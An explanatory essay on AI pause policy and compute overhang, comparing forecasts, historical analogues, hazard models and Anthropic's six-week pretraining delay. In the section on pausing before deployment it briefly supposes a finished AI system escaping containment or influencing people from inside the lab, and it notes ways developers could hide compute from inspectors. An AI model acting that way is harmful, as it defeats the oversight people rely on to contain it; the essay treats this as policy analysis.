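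Stein-Perlman expects AI progress to catch up partially after a pause. To think about how much, Stein-Perlman suggests imagining a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing, and better chips alone could produce a leap. If it would have been much worse, a leap also needs better methods.

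He asked the same question about a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and asked whether any lab could do one quickly without wasting most of the compute. The chips now exist. Colossus 2 would need about 190 days for such a run at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. It is still unclear how much better the resulting model would be than one trained with a tenth of the compute.

At the yearly growth rates from Genewein and colleagues (1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending and threefold for algorithms), the effective compute of the largest run grows about 1,400-fold over three ordinary years. The table shows how far it could jump after a three-year pause, depending on which inputs kept growing and were ready to use when the pause ended.

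| What grows during the pause | Jump in effective compute | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar only | 3.4-fold | 6 months |
| Compute per dollar and spending | 53-fold | 20 months |
| Compute per dollar and algorithms | 91-fold | 22 months |
| All three, at half their usual speed | 38-fold | 18 months |
| All three, at full speed | 1,400-fold | 3 years |

Better chips alone would recover only six months of the progress lost in a three-year pause. AI would leap ahead by several years only if researchers kept finding better methods during the pause and investors kept paying for larger data centres.

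### Would chips keep improving?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) replies that a pause would weaken demand for nearly everything that drives AI progress. Chipmakers would spend less on research and new factories, AI companies would spend less on research and on the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs take years to build up in sequence, so catching up after a pause might take developers almost as long as the same progress would have taken without one. It cites the chip shortage of the time as evidence that chipmakers are cautious about expanding even in a boom, and argues that they might be more cautious after losing orders from their largest customers.

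One commenter reached the opposite conclusion by estimating the gains over a three-year pause. Nvidia's new graphics card was four times as good at running models as the previous one, so three more generations would give a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms might contribute another 64-fold, and companies willing to double their spending each year would add a factor of eight. The combined gain would be about 32,000-fold.

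That is over twenty times the 1,400 in the table, mainly because the commenter assumed that hardware would improve fourfold a year. With the more recent estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, the table's figure would rise to about 11,000, which is closer to the commenter's. But the calculation assumes that the pause affects none of the three inputs. The post's writer disputes this, asking whether big labs would keep increasing what they were willing to spend if the pause lasted ten years.

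Other commenters gave reasons to expect chipmakers to keep investing during a pause. Nvidia also sells to gamers, and customers would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody could train better ones. Robots could use a lot of hardware without any further advance in AI. Companies have also committed to research and factories years ahead, so a cut in investment would take several years to show. One commenter thought a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue longer.

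Gamers could hardly replace today's AI companies' chip orders, but demand for running models is much stronger than in 2024. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that AI agents are so useful and consume so many tokens that the world needs all the compute now under construction. If so, a pause that affects only training would not leave data centres idle. But some investors are presumably paying for chips because they expect much better models, and a long pause would disappoint them. Chip production would probably keep growing during a short pause, though more slowly. Growth over a decade is much harder to predict.

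### Would algorithms and spending be ready?

A pause's effect on algorithms depends on what it forbids. One commenter on the 2024 post conceded that only hardware would keep improving if AI research were thoroughly halted. But the commenter thought governments would at most stop the largest training runs, so researchers could continue smaller experiments and about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. The mildest pause is the easiest to agree on, so the pause most likely to be agreed could leave the largest backlog.

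A narrow pause may achieve little. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. If the model is roughly right, the company would make up around 94% of the lost time. A ban on all large runs for several years could have a much greater effect, because the forecast covers only a short delay to one input.

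Stein-Perlman notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at large scale. Researchers might spend a pause collecting ideas that work in small experiments, then find that many fail in a large run. He also doubts that a lab unable to train larger models would make much faster progress on algorithms, because staff who work on scaling can't easily switch to algorithms.

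Spending could recover quickly if companies have kept using their chips for other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI by moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. A company that returned to the old split could more than triple its compute for capabilities research without buying more chips. Customers would also have been paying for the data centres during the restriction.

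But labs also need experience, which they can't get from money and chips alone. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better if the same lab had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, because its engineers would already have met some of the problems. Each generation of models also helps to produce the next, by writing code, earning money, attracting staff and generating data. Stein-Perlman expects these effects to make full catch-up less realistic, since a paused industry misses several rounds of them. After a five-year pause, labs might therefore have excellent chips but no engineers who had trained a model on even a tenth of them.

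But AI can also help developers catch up after a pause. Models that already write much of a company's code could still do so, and better hardware would let the company run more of them. A lab resuming development in 2026 would have far more of this help than Stein-Perlman could assume in 2023.

### Has it happened with other technologies?

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for historical examples of technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input to them kept getting better. On a graph, an overhang should appear as steady growth, then a flat stretch, then very rapid growth back to the old trend.

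Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One had 135 entries, mostly recording the cost and output of a technology over time, and the other had 21 case studies of technological progress. When a graph showed a pause followed by a sudden leap, he tried to find out what had caused the pause and what had ended it. He also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

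The closest match to a pause followed by a sudden leap was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War redirected industry. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Very few people were trying to build such cars, so developers of a more important technology might have obtained jet engines sooner and made smoother progress.

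Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but no war or law delayed them. Earlier generations of cable had usually needed one major design change each, while the fourth needed three to work together. It arrived late and brought a larger improvement. This delay is more like the missing idea in Shulman and Sandberg's argument than a pause imposed by a government.

Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, might have been a good test, because industrial methods improved a great deal while most alcohol production was illegal, but Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for production costs. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

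A reader suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a possible example of a leap after a pause. The Washington Naval Conference agreement effectively ended the building of new battleship fleets until it expired in 1936. Meanwhile, aircraft improved greatly, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. On one set of figures, the American navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The reader counted an eightfold increase in carriers over the war, giving smaller ones less weight.

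Heninger found an apparent overhang in naval data for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. He then consulted a writer on naval history, who convinced him that the data were too poor to use. They mixed warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The writer also pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Without the treaties or the war, it would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945. American shipyards were therefore meeting a new demand, so the growth is not evidence that they were returning to an earlier trend.

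Heninger concluded that overhangs are uncommon and that AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, although he still thought a leap plausible. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose costs were falling in the 1960s before stricter safety rules helped to push them up. Supporters hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper to build, as cheap as they were in the 1960s. Nobody expects them to become a million times cheaper, which is what it would take to catch up with the old trend extended to today.

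The search's main weakness is that few of these technologies were in the position AI would be in. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog argued that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI is paused. Technologies that stalled because their engineers ran out of ideas are little guide to that situation. In the one clear case where an outside event stopped progress while a crucial input improved, there was a partial leap. The search is therefore good evidence that such pauses are rare, but much weaker evidence about what would follow one.

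OpenAI's stalled pretraining, and the rapid gains that followed, may be an example within AI of a leap after a pause. But a legal pause might reduce investment across the industry and lead researchers to leave, which a technical failure inside one company doesn't do.

### How would a pause end?

Heninger also doubted that a leap would follow because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban will usually still exist when the ban is due to expire, and the restricted industry will have become poorer and less influential. When a ban does end, rules stricter than those before the ban often replace it. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, the Asilomar Conference replaced the halt with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. But restrictions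 often don't last. In one study of close state referendums that Heninger cites, only about 40% of the policies were still in force after a few decades.

Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end to a pause is plausible but far from inevitable. A limit on training might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or voters might change their minds about AI. A foreign breakthrough could also frighten a government into repealing the limit, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened the United States in 1957. Developers might also evade the limit. Inspectors can find a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations much more easily than one of 10<sup>20</sup>, but a run of any given size becomes harder to detect as chips get cheaper. The naval powers got round their limits in several ways, including loopholes and misreported weights, before Japan withdrew altogether.

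If the United States paused alone, competition with China would probably determine how long the pause lasted. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and advises the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The pause would then end suddenly, but after a year the backlog would still be fairly small. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. American companies could also use that compute to accelerate sharply if they felt threatened.

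An international agreement could last much longer, so it could also leave far more compute unused. The AI Futures Project, whose members are among the strongest advocates of slowing AI, supports such an agreement but calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that takeoff could be very fast if the agreement broke down. People can therefore support a pause while believing that an overhang is dangerous, and that belief gives them a reason to care about how the pause ends and about rules that restrain hardware as well as training.

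### Does it help to reach each level sooner?

A pause can give people more time even if developers fully catch up afterwards. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause delays AI that would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. Suppose superintelligence is two years away and everyone pauses for three. If developers catch up immediately afterwards, superintelligence arrives a year later than it would have, though researchers lose the months they would have spent with models just short of it. If superintelligence is five years away, the same pause with full catch-up doesn't delay it. The leap comes when the pause ends, and two years of ordinary progress follow before superintelligence arrives.

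How much is lost also depends on how fast developers use up the backlog. If the last stage before superintelligence would normally take two years, and developers take eighteen months to use up the backlog, researchers lose only six months with the most informative models. According to the post, a sizeable backlog is unlikely to disappear within a few months. If OpenAI's recent gains came from a backlog, they suggest that a company can use up much of one in under a year.

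Belrose thinks those lost months matter enormously because alignment researchers need capable models to test. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. Belrose considers most of their theoretical work before then a failure, and some of it misleading, and expects a pause to bring back the same conditions. The comparison is weaker in 2026, because researchers limited to today's models would have far more to study than those who worked before GPT-3. However, they still could not check whether their methods work on stronger models.

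The website of *If Anyone Builds It* answers that rushing through the levels of capability doesn't solve alignment either. It says that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing their motives, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. Building more systems as early as possible would not provide that knowledge. The site also argues that alignment research requires serial effort, so giving researchers a new model every few months can't speed it up. It calls Altman's argument an excuse and says his later rush to build more computing hardware showed it was hollow.

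Altman's conduct is evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show whether a slow takeoff is safer. The more important disagreement is over what researchers could do with the time. If they can find and correct the faults in each generation of AI before the next arrives, gradual progress is very valuable, and a pause that ends in a leap could do serious harm. If they can't, gradual progress still ends in the same failure, and extra years before the dangerous models exist are worth having even if progress is faster afterwards.

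Slower progress could also help people outside the labs. Thompson rejects the safety case for slowing down, but argues that rapid improvement has created other overhangs, including one in capability, and that slower improvement would reduce them. Companies and governments could use a pause to learn what existing models can do and put defences in place. But the backlog of chips would grow during the pause, which might leave companies and governments less time to prepare for the next generation of AI.

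## How much safety does a pause buy if compute keeps growing?

If developers catch up quickly after a pause, they might make two years' worth of normal capability progress in six months. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on where the danger comes from. If most of it comes from having AI of a certain level in the world, faster progress is safer because the world spends less time at that level. If it comes from each advance to an AI that nobody has tested before, speed may make no difference or a large one.

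### Danger from time and danger from speed

A state hazard builds up with the time spent in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step hazard comes from moving to a new situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A deployed AI model that might act against its developers' wishes is a state hazard, because it gets more chances to do so the longer it is in use. Training a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody has seen yet, brings a step hazard.

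Let v be the speed of progress, meaning the capability gained per month, and suppose that the step hazard per month is c × v<sup>k</sup>, where c is a constant. Crossing a stretch of capability of length D takes D ÷ v months, so the step hazard of the whole crossing is

c × v<sup>k</sup> × (D ÷ v) = c × D × v<sup>k − 1</sup>

If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for 24 months adds up to 0.24, which gives a 21% chance.

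Suppose that is the risk for developers working at normal speed. Other developers pause for 18 months and then make the same progress in six months, at four times the normal speed, so both groups finish on the same date.

| k | Hazard per month while catching up | Total over six months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.48 | 38% |
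| 2 | 16% | 0.96 | 62% |

When k is 1, catching up fast adds no risk, because six months at 4% a month are as dangerous as 24 months at 1% a month. When k is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of the crossing. So the worry that an overhang makes progress dangerously fast holds only if k is above 1, at least for step hazard.

Nobody has measured k. It would be 1 if each new model carried the same risk however many others developers trained that month. It would be higher if people need time between models, for example to find a fault in one and correct it before training the next. Belrose fears fast takeoffs for essentially this reason. It could be below 1 if models trained in the same month shared most of their faults, so that each additional model added little danger.

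State hazard works in the opposite direction, since a faster crossing leaves less time for it to build up. Suppose k is 2 and the crossing also carries a state hazard of 0.25% a month.

| Speed | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times normal | 6 | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| Normal | 24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Half of normal | 48 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| A quarter of normal | 96 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

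Half the normal speed is safest here. Going any slower adds more state hazard than it removes in step hazard. When k is 2, the safest speed is always the one at which the two hazards are equal. But the table leaves out the main reason to want a pause, which is that people might learn how to make AI safer in the meantime.

### Is slower technology safer in the long run?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive the same rule for technology in general, with ζ in place of the k in the formula above. Their simplest model has no step hazard, so the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. If the danger never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If the danger does eventually fall towards zero, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. So in this model a pause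 either raises the total risk or makes no difference.

They illustrate this by imagining that a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer than a year is now, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If humanity kept repeating the century, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

When the danger comes only from steps, stopping forever is the safest course because nobody takes the later steps. After a temporary pause, developers still go through the same levels as they would have without it, and only their speed may differ.

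Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what happens if society responds to danger by giving up some consumption for safety. Faster progress makes each month more dangerous, so it gives society a reason to spend more on precautions that month. In their model, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if

k < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly the danger falls when people cut back, and γ, which must be above 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both are 2, the threshold is 3 instead of 1, and going faster lowers risk even when k is 2.

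That result holds only if society has already begun making such sacrifices and makes them optimally. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, cited in the paper, think the real response to existential risk is far from optimal. The result also depends on precautions that each protect against several dangers. Testing wastewater for new diseases covers every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Some AI safety work, such as finding a reliable way to detect deception, is probably like wastewater testing. But a month spent testing one model does little to make the next one safer if the next one behaves differently.

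In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from it that allows for k above 1, in which case faster growth raises the risk from new experiments. The safest growth rate can then be finite, as in the table above, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

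These results are about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. An AI pause slows one technology while others continue, and the 2024 version includes an example that shows how much this difference matters. In the example, danger grows with technology, but safety tools and policies improve over time however fast technology grows. In one version of it, civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows roughly as the square root of time, and no chance if it grows as time to the power of 1.5. Slowing the dangerous technology is worthwhile in this example because safety keeps improving in the meantime.

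### A lab that starts a year late

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a slowdown that delays AI capability but not chips or safety research.

The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a lab's software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, as is the assumption that the leading country can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. Gan adds illustrative assumptions, including that a lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

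After a year, the lab has four times as much compute, so an eighth of it is as much as half was before. Compute keeps doubling on schedule, so the same is true at every later stage. A lab that starts a year late can therefore repeat the full-speed path exactly, reaching each milestone 12 months late, with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. In general:

share needed for capability research = 50% × 2<sup>−(months late ÷ 6)</sup>

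A delay of six months lowers the share to 25%, and a delay of 18 months to about 6%.

The lab can use the leftover compute for safety research, but it doesn't have to. Without a rule holding it to the old pace, it would presumably go back to spending half its compute on capability research and would move faster than it did on the old path. Growth in compute can therefore produce either an overhang or a large supply of extra safety research, depending on whether such a rule binds the lab.

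Under such a rule, the lab also doesn't need to know k. It spends as long on each stretch of capability as it would have without the delay, so catching up can't add any step hazard, even if k is 2 or 3.

### How much do the extra chips help?

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that makes every later model less dangerous. A month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure is also based on a judgement, in this case by the AI Futures Project, which thinks that requiring companies to prove their systems safe could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan interprets that as the effect of a 12-month pause. Twelve months at 8.3% leave about 36% of the original hazard, which brings the risk to roughly 40% once the small danger during the pause is included.

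Extra compute speeds up safety research, but much less than proportionally. Half of the usual learning comes from studying the lab's deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety research gets. Putting all the lab's compute into safety research raises that share twentyfold but makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

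This limits what compute growth can buy. On the old path, a year late, the lab can put 87.5% of its compute into safety research and learn 2.6 times as fast as usual. If its compute hadn't grown during the year, capability research would still need half of it, and the lab would learn 2.1 times as fast. Over the 18 months of development, the difference cuts the hazard of the last model by slightly more than half. That is a considerable gain, though a small one for a fourfold increase in chips. (Gan's main version counts only the share of compute, not the amount, so the gain is larger if safety research also benefits from simply having more chips.)

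The table shows what different plans achieve if safety research is as productive as Gan's estimate.

| What the lab does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Develops AI at full speed | 75% |
| Moves its capability compute to safety research for a year, then resumes with half its compute | 20% |
| Does the same for a year, then repeats the old path | 15% |
| Puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then repeats the old path with the usual 5% for safety | 9% |
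| Does the same for a year, then repeats the old path with all spare compute for safety | 2% |

Most of the fall in risk comes from a year of safety research near the start. Giving safety research more compute and keeping the lab to the old pace account for the rest, together lowering the risk from 20% to 2%. The pause begins six weeks into the takeoff in the second row and immediately in the others.

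### Two promises that may conflict

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and Gan mainly asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing this. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. In the example, the ceiling is 4.9% a month across three companies, or about 1.6% for each.

Without any safety knowledge, the mere existence of the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve that danger 5.8 times. If all the lab's compute went to safety and the research were as productive as Gan estimates, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all 5.8 would take about 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Because 17.2 months is 57% of 30, no plan can meet both the danger ceiling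 and the delay limit if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates.

The most cautious plan in the table spends a year on pure safety research, then follows the old path, with all spare compute going to safety. It keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

At 69%, the plan's lower limit, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, which Gan compares with 75% at full speed. If anything, the comparison favors full speed, because the 75% assumes that safety research is as productive as estimated. But customers would get nothing from the lab for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of its services. A company seems unlikely to agree to that, or to survive it, unless its competitors had to do the same.

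If the regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as estimated, a plan that takes much less from customers would keep both promises. The lab would do only safety research for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services, but still about half of the value in the first two years. This plan would leave a risk of 8%, compared with 2% for the more cautious plan at the same productivity. Good evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very useful to a regulator.

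The ceiling alone protects people much less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk in these plans is far lower because the hazard is well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Much also depends on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of those lessons stop applying as capability rises over the takeoff, learning first keeps both promises only if safety research is more productive than Gan estimates. Anyone who thinks the most serious faults appear only in very capable models should expect such a loss and trust the 8% less.

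The AI Futures Project's figure of 75% is also on the high side. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10% for extremely bad outcomes from AI. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the 57% and 69%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but the same sacrifice by customers then prevents much less expected harm.

### What if the wait teaches nothing?

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even in what might seem the worst case for the overhang. In this case, safety research achieves nothing, and when the pause ends, the lab again spends half of its now much larger compute on capability research.

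Keeping the first model in use for an extra year adds only 0.028 to the total hazard because that model is fairly harmless. When development resumes, the lab has more compute than it would have had without the pause, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels, which reduces the total hazard by 0.201. A pause that starts later keeps a more dangerous model in use, so it adds more hazard while the reduction hardly changes. A 12-month pause that starts after about month 12.8 of the takeoff raises the total risk.

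The overhang helps in this case only because Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that k is 1 and hurrying adds no risk. If k is instead 2, and the hazard at the old speed is unchanged, catching up adds about 0.29 of step hazard. This outweighs the saving, so the pause at the start raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. The break-even value of k is roughly 1.6. Nobody has measured k, so a pause in which nobody learns anything could be slightly good or slightly bad.

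Pauses do worse in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest 2024 model, where they never lower the total risk. Technology resumes at its old speed, so the lost time is never made up, and nobody learns anything during the pause. Gan gets a similar result for a long slowdown without useful research. If the lab spends only 7.7% of its compute on capability research throughout, the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

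For an early pause, the effect of catching up is small compared with the effect of useful research. In Gan's scenario, a wasted year changes the risk by a few percentage points in either direction, while a year of productive safety research lowers it by more than 50 points. Even if k were 2 and a lab caught up at four times the normal speed, safety research would only have to cut the hazard to a quarter of its original level to compensate. By Gan's estimate, that would take about six months with all the lab's compute, or 16 months with the usual 5%.

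### Deaths during the delay

Gan counts what customers lose during a delay. People also die during a delay, about 170,000 a day, mostly from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how many of them superintelligence might save. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, launching it would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. This limit is so high because the assumed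 gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait until superintelligence is safer. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching when that chance has fallen to

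(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Another year of waiting costs people about a 2.4% chance of dying before they can benefit, so it is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk from AI by about that much. These are the waiting times that the formula gives:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
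| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if the risk is already low or if safety work is fast enough to be finished soon. A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily.

Caring about people alive now is not in itself an objection to a pause. Gan's estimate of 8.3% a month is equivalent to about 64% a year. If safety work lowered the probability of catastrophe at that rate, starting from 75%, Bostrom's formula would give an optimal wait of 3.4 years, by which time the risk would be about 2%. That is much longer than the one-year delay in Gan's scenario, though the comparison is rough because the two models define risk differently. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's ethics could therefore want a longer pause than Gan's regulator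 could allow.

The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill is less likely than a healthy 20-year-old to survive a long wait, and has less to lose from a launch that goes wrong. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

The main objection is that the person-affecting view leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay of a few years would prevent only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose that the risk is 20%, that safety work halves it each year, and that each year of delay loses a millionth of the future's value. The best wait is then about 17 years, compared with 2.6 years in the table.

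Other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, would shorten the best wait to about seven years if together they had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year until superintelligence arrived and removed them. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about state risk, and it shows that concern for future generations doesn't always favour a long delay. Bostrom deliberately restricts this paper to existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

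### Pause early, or just before deployment?

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up dramatically once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and get its help. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

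In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is the beginning of the takeoff. The two differ mainly on when safety research is most useful. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time in Gan's model to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Even then the advantage is modest: the chance of catastrophe is 27% instead of 30%.

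In Gan's model, even a short pause that moves all capability compute to safety research adds risk if it starts at the very end, from month 16.7 on. By then people are living with a highly dangerous system, and few later models remain for the research to make safer. Bostrom's pause, however, comes before full deployment. The state hazard during that pause might be much lower than in Gan's model if the developer can contain the finished system and run only as many copies as the researchers need, but it might not be if the system can escape or influence people from inside the lab.

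Bostrom doesn't include growing compute in his calculations, but he lists an overhang of compute or algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire. He warns that a pause could last so long that people could run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware. A short pause mostly avoids this problem. If compute doubles every six months, a lab has 41% more after three months, four times as much after a year, and 64 times as much after three years.

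## Can a slowdown be designed to limit unused compute?

If a rule limits AI research, someone must still decide what happens to the chips. They can be stockpiled, used to serve customers or run safety experiments, or never shipped. When the rule ends, they can return to capability research all at once or gradually. Each choice needs a different kind of inspection and can fail in a different way.

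| What happens to hardware | What inspectors must check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate while training is limited | Where the chips are and what they are running | Hidden clusters, or a collapse that frees the whole backlog |
| Chips go to customers or safety research | How each company divides its compute | Disguised capability research, or a quick return to the old division |
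| A cap limits chip production | What factories produce and where it goes | Factories outside the agreement, or better algorithms |
| Chips return to research in stages | How dangerous each new stage is | Pressure on assessors, or a government that abandons the schedule |

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A slowdown that covers one training run and leaves other research alone creates hardly any backlog but also gains hardly any time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of Anthropic's model weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely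 more than a few months apart.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two or three days in the arrival of dangerous AI. The six-week figure is instead the delay in starting one training run.

The gap arises because most research doesn't wait for the run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt, similar to the earlier one for research speed:

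speed of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Putting off a pretraining run reduces neither input. Researchers keep testing ideas, presumably with some of the chips that the run would have used, and a run in January can include what they found in December. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 42 × 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or about 2.4 days. (The 6% is chosen to match the estimate, and the AI Futures Project's own model is far more detailed.) If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set research back by 14 days, so putting off a run should matter more as AI does more of the research.

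*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment. Moving them could matter more than the delay. If they made up 5% of the labour behind capability research, which is a guess, the formula implies that research would slow by 2.8%, or ten days over a year.

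A short wait repeated for every model can also achieve more than a longer one-time wait. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the driver has to stop.

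One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was a slowdown, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need the time and chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. Outsiders could settle this if they knew how Anthropic had used its compute before and after November.

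### Moving chips to customers and safety research

The simplest rule the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies in August 2026 would require them to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would amount to a pause, and the group thinks the government could impose it with little preparation. Companies could evade the rule by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

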